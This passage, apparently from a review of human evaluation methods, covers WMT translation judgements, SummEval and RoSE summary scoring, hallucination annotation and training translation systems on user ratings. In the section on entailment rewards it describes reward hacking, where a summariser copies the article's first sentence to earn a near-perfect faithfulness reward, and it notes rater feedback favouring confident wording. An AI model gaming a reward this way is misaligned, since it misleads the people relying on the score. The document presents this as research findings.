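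With 15 systems, the current leader has a 30% chance of selection at each step, the runner-up 15% and the last system 2%. If the order never changed, 1,500 judgements would include about 450 of the leader and 30 of the last system, compared with 100 of each under equal sampling. Every system keeps some chance of selection, so one that starts badly can recover.

To test the method, Zouhar and colleagues replayed 290,000 human judgements from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025, revealing each judgement only when the method selected it. They compared the resulting ranking with the one from all the data, using a form of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. Sampling by rank averaged 0.951, compared with 0.924 for equal sampling. A procedure with access to the complete results also reached 0.951, so there was little room for improvement.

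The results depend heavily on how Zouhar and colleagues weighted the ranks. Each system's weight was 1 divided by the square of its rank, and a pair's weight was the product of the two systems' weights. Swapping the first and second systems therefore counts 0.25, while swapping the fourteenth and fifteenth counts about 1/11,000 as much. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, sampling by rank is the best strategy for these weights, and equal sampling is best if every rank matters equally. The method suits someone who wants to know which system is best. A team that finishes twelfth will learn less than before about whether it really beat the team in thirteenth place, although in 2025 a weak system might have received no human judgements at all.

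One of the assumptions, that every system's scores vary by the same amount, does not hold in WMT's data. Sampling by rank also keeps collecting judgements on a leader that is already far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues therefore tried a method that picks the system whose next judgement would most increase the ranking's certainty. It averaged 0.950, so the extra calculation brought no improvement in this test.

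Unequal numbers of judgements can also distort the averages. If the hardest segments come first, a system that reviewers judge only twenty times is scored only on hard segments, while the leader is also scored on easier ones. To correct for this, the researchers treat each score as the sum of the system's quality, the segment's easiness and random noise. They estimate quality and easiness from the judgements so far and use the estimates to fill in the missing scores. When they put hard segments first, after allowing for how long each takes to judge, this correction raised the result for sampling by rank from 0.949 to 0.962.

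Zouhar and colleagues also acknowledge that reviewers will see better and better translations as an evaluation goes on and may become stricter without noticing. Their test could not detect this because it reused scores from people who had seen strong and weak systems equally often.

In 2026, WMT also began giving instructions with each text, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or keep a file format intact, and it counts failure to follow them as an error. Human translations are scarcer too. Many language pairs have none, and WMT (2026) says any references will be machine translations that people have post-edited or a program has selected. This leaves little opportunity to compare systems with independent human translators, as earlier campaigns did.

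### Several translations on one screen

The 2026 contest also began showing reviewers several systems' translations of a document side by side, instead of just one. Reviewers still mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100, so the organisers can simply average the scores. WMT (2026) tests error-detection programs against the marked errors and learned metrics against the scores, so any flaw in the new method could carry over to the programs that developers tune on these data.

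Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this method on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. They expected that an error in one version would help reviewers notice it in another, that seeing several possible translations would make their scores more consistent, and that reading the source once for several versions would save time. They used 97 segments from 38 documents, which were news, short narrated videos and social media posts. All the reviewers were professional translators.

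Contrastive ESA also has a new scale, with steps of 5 points and descriptions of five bands. A translation in the top band, from 85 to 100, needs little or no proofreading, while one in the bottom band, from 0 to 20, needs complete retranslation. To test the scale separately, the researchers had reviewers judge four translations one at a time, with either the old ESA or the new version. Two reviewers' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average with the old version and 13.4 with the new one. Reviewers using the new version marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, but took 167 seconds per segment instead of 151.

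The main experiment used only the new version. It covered ten translations, one of them by a person, plus two repeats to check whether reviewers were consistent. Reviewers saw one, two, three or four translations at a time, in random order. Each reviewer saw all twelve versions of a document in the same arrangement, and a second set of reviewers repeated the work. The table gives differences in points on the 100-point scale, and smaller differences are better.

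| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two reviewers | Difference between one reviewer's two scores | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 3rd |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing reviewers three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31% and gave the best agreement between reviewers. Reviewers were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one translation, though those figures are very uncertain. Time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news but stayed at about 55 for social media posts. Of six reviewers asked how many translations they could handle at once, two said two, three said three and one said four.

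Reviewers saved time partly by marking fewer errors. With three translations on screen, they marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Seeing other versions may have convinced them that an unusual phrase was acceptable, or they may have overlooked more errors. The experiment has no independent list of the real errors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

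Showing reviewers several translations at once may also bias the scores. Zouhar and colleagues tested for three such biases. A translation's position on the screen had almost no effect on its score. Similarly worded neighbours, which might have made a shared error easier to spot, also had little effect. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. With three translations on screen, the effect was 0.6 or 1.4 points, depending on whether the researchers measured competition by the best neighbour or by the average of both.

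They consider this bias negligible because random grouping spreads it across the systems and because it is smaller than the gaps between systems. The second reason does not hold for the two leading systems, which were only 0.6 points apart. Random grouping is a better reason, but dynamic sampling could weaken it. As reviewers see fewer translations from weak systems, the remaining translations appear alongside stronger ones, so a system that reviewers judge mostly late in the campaign could lose slightly more points than one they judged early.

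The human translation rose from fifth place to third as reviewers saw more translations at once. Some of that is probably chance, since it was only a point behind the third-place system when translations were shown one at a time. Its gap to first place shrank more clearly, from 4.9 points with one translation on screen to 1.9 with three and 1.4 with four. Seeing the human translation next to the machines' may have helped reviewers appreciate it. Yet WMT's own reviewers, who saw one translation at a time, ranked the human translation alone in first place for Japanese in 2025. They were different people, and their test set was larger and included literature.

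With the new version of ESA and one translation on screen, reviewers took 167 seconds per segment in the small test and 78 in the main experiment. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this difference to the different reviewers and the different mix of systems. It is much larger than the difference they obtained by adding translations to the screen.

### Specialists who took their time

Popov and colleagues, most of whom work at the technology company Yandex, investigated how much the results depend on the reviewers. They recruited 13 specialists with degrees in translation or linguistics and substantial professional experience, who had to pass an interview and a test in which they corrected machine translations, using the context and checking facts. The specialists judged 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 test set, each in eight Russian versions. Seven versions came from the highest-rated systems,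 including Yandex's own, and one from a human translator.

They used a new scheme called RATE, which has ten error categories plus one for anything else. Four of the categories cover changes of meaning, such as mistranslation and omission, and six cover problems such as grammar, fluency and inconsistency. For each error, the specialist adds a comment and a severity rating from 1, for a debatable point, to 5, for serious damage to the meaning or readability. The specialist then scores the segment's accuracy and fluency, each from 0 to 100.

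If the specialists found more errors than WMT's reviewers, either their skill or the new scheme could be the cause, so Popov and colleagues had a control group judge the same translations with ESA. These in-house evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a translation degree or experience as translators.

| | WMT reviewers with ESA | Control group with ESA | Specialists with RATE |
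|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment for each system | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Human translation's rank by 0–100 score | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

About two-thirds of the increase in errors found appeared in the control group, which used ESA unchanged. This group also found almost as many major errors as the specialists, who mainly added minor ones. Most of the increase therefore doesn't depend on the new scheme or on a translation degree. It probably has more to do with how carefully people worked, since the control group spent over four times as long as WMT's reviewers.

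The comparison is imperfect because the control group saw all eight translations at once and had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian. Showing more translations at once is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase, because reviewers in the Japanese experiment marked fewer errors when they saw more translations. The extra examples could have had some effect. The gap between the control group and the specialists could come from the people or from RATE, because both changed. Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have the same people use every scheme.

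Finding more errors is an improvement only if the errors are real. The specialists' marks covered 90% of those by WMT's reviewers, while WMT's covered only 21% of the specialists'. But the calculation counts a segment as fully covered if the other group marked nothing in it, which inflates the coverage of WMT's sparse marks. The specialists' marks covered 65% of the control group's, and the control group's covered 52% of the specialists'. When three members of the control group marked each segment, the marks of pairs of members overlapped by 59%. The specialists therefore differed from the control group about as much as its members differed from each other. Only one specialist judged each segment, so agreement among specialists can't be measured.

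The longer judgements separated the systems better. On this sample, the scores from WMT's reviewers could not reliably distinguish seven of the eight translations. The control group's scores divided the eight into six groups, and the specialists' scores divided them into seven. WMT's order was largely undecided, so the changes in rank do not simply contradict it.

The human translation's rank depends on the scoring method. On the 0–100 scores, it rose from third with WMT's reviewers to first with the specialists, 0.07 points ahead of a system from Dubformer. But when errors are counted as in MQM, it fell from first to third. It rose on the 0–100 scores partly because Popov and colleagues averaged the specialists' accuracy and fluency scores, while reviewers using ESA were told to score mainly for meaning.

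| Version | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent. This reverses the old expectation that a machine's smooth text hides its mistakes, and it fits the suggestion that WMT's reviewers reward literary translations for being free of errors rather than for reading well. A single score can hide the difference between accuracy and fluency. Someone choosing a system for medicine leaflets would look first at accuracy, while a publisher of novels might accept slightly less accuracy for better Russian.

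The evidence that machines are more accurate than human translators is narrower than the evidence that careful reviewers find more errors. It comes from one language pair and one human translation, which scored less than 3 points below the best machine. A better translator might have closed that gap. The sample also included 66 speech segments from the 2024 test set, whose faulty transcripts had lowered human translators' scores in German and Spanish and may have done the same in Russian.

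Yandex's system was among those ranked, which is a reason for caution, but it gained little from the new RATE score. RATE adds up the severities of all the errors and gives fluency more influence than MQM does. The system ranked fourth on RATE, compared with fifth on both the scores from WMT's reviewers and the specialists' average of accuracy and fluency. It ranked third for fluency and sixth for accuracy. Popov and colleagues have published the judgements, so others can recalculate the rankings with different weights.

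Cost is the larger obstacle to using such specialists at WMT. At median speeds, the 3,976 judgements would take about 420 hours with RATE but under 40 at the speed of WMT's reviewers, and the specialists earned twice the control group's hourly rate.

### Starting from a machine's marks

In AI-assisted ESA, which is meant to save some of that time, a language model or learned metric highlights suspected errors before the evaluator opens the translation. The evaluator removes false alarms, adjusts the severities, adds anything the program missed and then gives the score. Popov and colleagues report that this kind of help reduces costs while maintaining the evaluation's quality.

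Reviewers may stay too close to the suggestions, a problem called anchoring. They may check only the highlighted errors and stop looking for others, or assume that a translation with no highlights is good and score it accordingly. Measuring agreement between reviewers can't reveal the problem, because the same suggestions are likely to mislead them all in the same direction.

The effect of anchoring would depend on what the program misses. In the Russian study, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4o to mark errors, covered 44% of the specialists' marks, and the learned metric xCOMET-XXL covered 33%. A reviewer who only checked either program's suggestions would miss more than half of what a specialist found, and Thellmann and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 suggests that newer models miss a similar share. To measure the effect, evaluators could give the same translations to two similar groups of reviewers,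 only one of which sees suggestions, and compare how often each group finds the errors that the program missed.

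## Judging summaries for coverage and factual accuracy: SummEval and RoSE

A reviewer can check each sentence of a translation against a sentence in the source, but the sentences of a summary have no such counterparts. To confirm one claim, the reviewer may have to search the whole article, and to notice that something is missing, they first have to decide what matters in it. The SummEval study used rating scales to make these judgements, and the RoSE study used lists of facts.

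### Four scores for each summary

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of summaries that 16 neural systems generated for 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary, producing 12,800 sets of scores. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

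Reviewers saw an article with five summaries at a time, one of them the reference. They gave each summary four scores from 1 to 5:

- *Coherence* is how well the sentences build on one another to form an organised account.
- *Consistency* is whether the article supports every statement, which is accuracy under another name.
- *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting.
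- *Relevance* is whether the summary contains the important information and nothing else. Reviewers deducted marks for repetition and excess detail as well as for gaps.

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and equals 1 when reviewers agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and only 0.41 for the experts. The experts then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points from a colleague's, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's scores during the recheck, so alpha may have risen partly because some experts deferred to their colleagues.

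The crowd workers' average scores barely correlated with the experts'. The researchers illustrate the difference with three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover at Buckingham Palace.

| Summary | Reviewers | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
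| Confusing pronouns and factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but with repeated words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The crowd workers gave the summary with factual errors a higher score for consistency than the accurate but repetitive one. They also tended to give each summary four similar scores. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers formed an overall impression of each summary and let it influence every score. If so, asking for four scores gives a developer little more information than asking for one.

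The experts also marked down the human-written references, which averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. The first three sentences of the article, copied verbatim, averaged 4.16 and 4.14. The references were separate bullet points that had been joined into a paragraph, and some advertised other stories on the website. Systems trained to imitate them were therefore learning from texts that the experts considered worse than the article's opening sentences.

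### Turning a reference into a list of facts

Relevance is difficult to score because each reviewer has to decide alone what is important. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, leaves that decision to several people who each write a reference summary. Annotators list the facts in these references and weight each fact by the number of writers who included it. A system's summary earns more credit for including a fact that four writers chose than one that only a single writer chose.

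Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified this idea for a large set of evaluations called RoSE. They used one reference per article and gave every fact the same weight. Their unit is the atomic content unit (ACU), a single fact with just enough context to make sense by itself. The procedure is as follows:

1. A researcher splits the reference into units. Each sentence yields one unit for its main statement and one for each further fact.
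2. Crowd workers who have passed a test read a system's summary and decide, for each unit, whether the summary contains it. The wording doesn't have to match.
3. A program divides the number of units found by the total number.

Suppose the reference for the library story is "Mill Street library will close in June because the council cannot afford the repairs." It contains three units:

- Mill Street library will close.
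- The library will close in June.
- The council cannot afford the repairs.

A system writes "Mill Street library will close in June, and a mobile library will visit the street twice a week." This summary contains the first two units but not the third, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

A long summary could score well by including nearly everything, so Liu and colleagues also calculate a score adjusted for length. If a summary has more words (*s*) than the reference (*r*), they multiply its score by *e* to the power of (1 − *s*/*r*)/α. The constant α controls the size of the penalty, and they set it to 2 for CNN/DailyMail. They don't adjust the scores of summaries that are no longer than the reference. The system's sentence has 18 words and the reference has 14, so the multiplier is 0.87 and the adjusted score is 0.58.

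The mobile library in this example matters to borrowers, but the summary gets no credit for mentioning it because the reference doesn't, and the extra words lower the adjusted score. The score would also be the same if the system had falsely written "twice a day". ACUs measure coverage of the reference, so someone still has to check accuracy separately.

RoSE contains about 22,000 scored summaries that 28 systems produced from two collections of news articles and one of chat conversations. The researchers spent about 150 hours writing the units. Agreement (alpha) on the matching was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. However, deciding whether one fact is present is easier than scoring relevance from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues add that high agreement does not guarantee correct answers.

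RoSE also calculated how many articles an evaluation needs. Most recent studies had used between 50 and 100. When two systems differed by one or two points on ROUGE, 100 articles would reveal a significant difference in ACU scores only about 20% of the time, and 500 articles only about half the time.

### Preferences that don't depend on the article

Liu and colleagues then compared four ways of judging the same set of summaries, which 12 systems had written for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. In the first, crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 without seeing the article, so the scores reflect their prior preferences about summaries. In the second, they read the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points. In the third, they scored how similar the summary's content was to that of the reference summary. The fourth was the ACU method, adjusted for length.

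The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, so reading the article hardly changed which systems the workers favoured. Summary length correlated with the scores almost as strongly, at 0.83 without the article and 0.88 with it. The scores workers gave after reading the article had a correlation of −0.09 with the adjusted ACU scores, although both were supposed to measure whether a summary had the right content.

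Some correlation with length is reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of an article. A well-written summary may also seem good with or without the source. A more direct test compared scores from four workers who had each judged about 20 articles. Their scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' scores with the same article. Personal taste therefore predicted a worker's scores better than the scores of others who had read the article did, although four workers is a very small sample.

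The choice of method mattered even more when the researchers included large language models. BART and BRIO in the table below are smaller models trained on the dataset's references. T0 and GPT-3 had no such training for this test.

| Summaries by | Score without the article | Score with the article | Similarity to the reference | Share of ACUs found | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
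| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 came first when workers judged freely and last when they compared content with the reference. Length can't explain its lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long on average. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to please people's general taste instead of summarising better. That risk applies to training on overall comparisons, the method OpenAI tried on Reddit posts in 2020.

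GPT-3's low ACU score is not conclusive evidence against it, however. In one football story, BRIO's summary contained seven of the reference's nine facts and GPT-3's contained three, yet workers who had read the article scored GPT-3's 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. One fact GPT-3 omitted, that the injured player, Oscar, is Brazilian, counted as much as the referee's refusal to award a penalty, which both summaries reported. The Pyramid method's weights might have reduced the gap. BRIO had also been trained on thousands of references whose facts were chosen in the same way, and SummEval's experts rated those references poorly. Scores may therefore depend on workers' taste when they judge freely, and on how closely a summary imitates one writer's choices when they use ACUs.

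### Finding claims that the source does not support

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators look only for unsupported claims. They sampled 500 BBC articles and collected one-sentence summaries of each from four models, along with the BBC's own introductory sentence. Three trained annotators read each article and highlighted any words in the summaries that the article didn't support. They did not mark paraphrases or reasonable inferences.

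The annotators divided these unsupported passages, called hallucinations, into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the article, and an extrinsic one adds information that isn't there. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but a model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The UKIP error could be intrinsic, since the article mentions UKIP, but the name Nigel is extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the article.

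Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked as a hallucination. So did 77% of the BBC's own introductory sentences, in which journalists often include a fact that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Training on these sentences gives models many examples of summaries with unsupported details, but not the journalists' knowledge of the story.

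An unsupported claim can still be true, so in a second round the annotators checked the models' hallucinated summaries using the article, Wikipedia and Google. The best model, BERTS2S, had hallucinations in 73.1% of its summaries. Hallucinated summaries that all three annotators judged to be true made up only 7.8% of all its summaries.

These rates are high partly because of the task. Compressing an article into one sentence forces a model to rephrase, and the introductory sentences encourage it to add information. Most of SummEval's systems copied heavily from longer articles, and the experts' consistency scores for them were mostly above 4.6 out of 5. Fabbri and colleagues also cite earlier work that found invented facts in up to 30% of summaries.

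More recent models make subtler errors. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models for conclusions broader than those in the original text. For example, if a paper reports that a drug helped the patients in one trial, a summary might state that the drug helps patients. A reviewer who checked only names and numbers would miss this error. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

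Checking a claim takes still more skill when the source is a set of documents in several languages. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models summarise customer reviews of products and restaurants. In 86% of the examples, the summary must be in a language that none of the reviews is written in. Evaluators judge faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence separately, much as in SummEval. The organisers also gave language models the same instructions as the human evaluators, to see how closely their scores would match the humans'.

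### Confident wording

Reviewers can miss an error because of how a text is worded. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers first marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to do the task lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and contradictions of the source lowered it much less. A developer who collects only overall scores therefore gets a weak signal about accuracy.

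The workers also had trouble judging factual errors separately from other faults. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers still marked more factual errors in these responses, probably because they had already decided that the responses were bad.

For the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the models' writing with four separate hidden instructions: to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, and to use complex language. Different groups of workers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 texts, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

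The crowd workers found fewer factual errors and contradictions of the source than the researchers did. They missed more of these errors in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without an instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

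The researchers knew what the experiment was testing, so their own marks are not an independent standard. Only one of the three tasks was summarisation, and for many requests the workers had no source text that would settle whether a claim was true. A reviewer of a summary can check the article, but the Buckingham Palace example suggests that crowd workers don't always do so, or miss things when they do.

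Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes the other, since better answers may also sound more confident. If confidence does raise the scores, training on them will teach models to sound confident. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

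### Rewards for separate qualities

To keep tone and taste from outweighing accuracy, researchers have scored accuracy separately with a textual entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. If the article says that the library will close in June, "The library will close this summer" follows from it, but "The library will reopen in June" does not. A summary that contains only claims supported by the article should get a high score.

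Maynez and colleagues trained an entailment model on general sentence pairs, not on summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with their annotators' judgements of whether a summary was free of hallucinations, compared with 0.20 for the best version of ROUGE. They then used it to pick the best of the four models' summaries for each article, a method called best-of-n selection. This raised the share of summaries without hallucinations from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%. Training the entailment model further on the annotators' marks raised the share only slightly, to 31.7%, but the chosen summaries overlapped more with the references.

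The improvement was small partly because most of the candidate summaries contained hallucinations. Reinforcement learning with the entailment score as the reward isn't limited to those candidates, but it can lead to reward hacking. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence. A policy could therefore earn a nearly perfect reward by copying one sentence, however trivial. They also note that other researchers had already used entailment as a reward without testing whether it made summaries more faithful.

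Roit and colleagues tested this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). They rewarded a summarization model when an entailment model classified its summary as supported by the source, with the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. They reported that human evaluators rated the new summaries as more faithful and their content as better selected. The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent empty or copied summaries, but a very strong penalty would leave the hallucinations in place.

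Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, built a reward from several human judgements at once. They trained two annotators, who worked on 1,000 everyday conversations for a total of about 80 hours at $25 an hour. For each conversation, the annotators did two things:

1. They highlighted between three and eight passages that a summary should draw on, such as a speaker's intention, an event or a reason for something.
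2. They compared three pairs of machine summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage, conciseness and overall quality. For each quality, they chose one of five answers, from "A mostly better" to "B mostly better".

A program uses the highlights to compute a coverage reward. It represents the summary and each passage of the conversation as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The reward is the summary's total similarity to the highlighted passages minus its total similarity to the other passages.

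Chen and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model with a separate output for each of the five qualities. The sum of these outputs served as a second reward, with one and a half times the weight of the coverage reward. They then trained the policy, a version of BART that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, to increase the combined reward.

Crowd workers compared the resulting summaries of 200 new conversations with those from the original BART model. The majority preferred the new summary 82% of the time. Careful annotation also seems to have helped. In a smaller test with 400 conversations, summaries scored 47.6 on ROUGE-1 when the feedback came from annotators who had completed their training, and 46.3 when it came from annotators without extensive training.

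It's less clear that the summaries became more accurate. The crowd workers were told to consider accuracy, but they gave only one overall preference. The reward model's output for accuracy matched people's preferences 56.8% of the time, the lowest of the five and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The coverage reward can't make up for this, because "She agreed to come" and "She refused to come" are similar enough in subject to get similar scores. Because the outputs are added together, fluency and thoroughness can also offset a false statement.

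Collecting separate judgements takes time, so researchers have also used language models to make them. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song and colleagues used a model to judge summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In the most detailed version, it checked each sentence against the source and matched the summary against a list of key facts, much as RoSE's workers did with ACUs. They turned the results into preference pairs and trained a policy on them without a separate reward model. They reported that detailed feedback on all three qualities worked better than a single overall score, and that their 8-billion-parameter model produced better summaries than a Llama 3 model nearly ten times its size.

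## Ratings, comparisons and clicks as feedback for translation systems

Trained annotators can judge a text on several qualities. People using a translation service rarely give more than a star rating or a click, but there are millions of them and nobody has to pay them. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tried to train translation systems on this kind of feedback. They disagreed about whether the systems improved because of the feedback or as a side effect of the training.

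### One translation, one score

A translation service shows each user one translation, and the user may give it one score. Facebook, for example, let users rate translated posts from one to five stars. Developers can't tell from the score alone which word was wrong, what the correct translation is, or whether the user would have preferred another version. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a player learns only what the chosen machine paid out. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) calculates that a 20-word sentence has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations if the vocabulary has 50,000 words, and the user scores only one of them.

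Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, tried this kind of learning on the statistical systems that preceded neural ones. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, adapted it to neural systems. Their training repeats four steps:

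1. The system receives a source sentence.
2. It draws one translation at random, so that the translations it rates as more probable come up more often.
3. The user returns a score.
4. A program adjusts the system to make that translation more or less probable.

The system has to translate reasonably well before training on feedback begins. An untrained system would produce only gibberish, and if every output scores zero, it has nothing to learn from.

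Neither study had real users. A program compared each translation with a hidden reference and passed on only the resulting BLEU score. With this simulated feedback, a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament debates improved by up to 5.89 BLEU points on TED talks. (These studies multiply BLEU by 100, so a perfect score is 100 instead of 1.)

### The policy gradient and its baseline

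The fourth step usually relies on a policy gradient, which updates the system's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α (*r* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system gives translation *y* of source *x*, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. The user's score is *r*, α controls the size of the step, and the baseline *b* is typically the average of earlier scores. The update makes a translation more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

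Suppose a system can translate the leaflet's warning in only two ways. It gives the dangerous version, "Take the tablet on an empty stomach", a probability of 0.60 and the correct one, "Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach", a probability of 0.40. Readers would score the first 0.3 and the second 0.9. The table shows the effect of a single update, with α set to 1 and one adjustable number for each translation.

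| Translation drawn | Score | Its probability before | After, without a baseline | After, with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablet…" | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| "Do not take the tablet…" | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Without a baseline, the dangerous translation becomes more probable whenever the system draws it, because its score of 0.3 is still positive. Over many draws this does no harm, because the correct translation's probability rises much more whenever the system draws that one. Both methods favour the correct translation equally on average, but the baseline makes individual steps less erratic.

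The baseline matters more when developers can't sample new translations. Companies don't want to risk updating a live system on unchecked feedback, so they log the translations and scores and train on them later. The log contains only the translation the system ranked most probable for each input. As Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, training on such a log without a baseline can ignore a bad translation but never actively discourage it.

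Real systems build translations word by word, but a single score applies to the whole sentence. A low score for the dangerous translation therefore makes "tablet" and "stomach" less probable too, although neither word is wrong. A system needs many scores for many different sentences to distinguish the good words from the bad.

### Simulated raters with human faults

Unlike BLEU, people don't always give the same translation the same score. Nguyen and colleagues studied how much of this inconsistency this kind of training could tolerate. They trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on TED talks, then continued training them on about 165,000 more sentences per language pair, using only scores. Their baseline was the score a second neural network predicted from the source and the words produced so far, rather than a simple average.

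When the reward was the undistorted BLEU score, the average score of the translations rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scores | Rounding to a few levels | None with six or more levels. With only 0 and 1, scores still rose by at least a point |
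| Inconsistent scores | Adding random errors as large as those of real crowd workers | About 30% smaller |
| Harsh or generous scores | Raising every score to a fixed power | At most 10% smaller in most settings, but 35% smaller for Chinese with the harshest raters |

The simulated raters' random errors were based on slider ratings from WMT, where one person could easily give a translation averaging 50 any score from 20 to 80. The harshest simulated rater turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, which left almost no difference between a mediocre translation and a terrible one.

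The simulated raters behind these encouraging results were easier to learn from than real ones. Their random errors were independent, so they cancelled out over thousands of sentences. Real users may give one star because a parcel came late, which has nothing to do with the translation, or consistently overrate translations that are fluent but wrong. Almost all the sentences had also appeared in the earlier supervised training. On new texts, training on the undistorted scores improved the Chinese system by 0.86 points, while further training on references improved it by 1.18.

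### Stars and searches at eBay

The first test with real users took place on eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Users who hovered over a title saw the English original and a five-star scale for rating the translation. The log described in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) contains 69,412 titles with about 148,000 ratings. Half of the titles were rated five stars.

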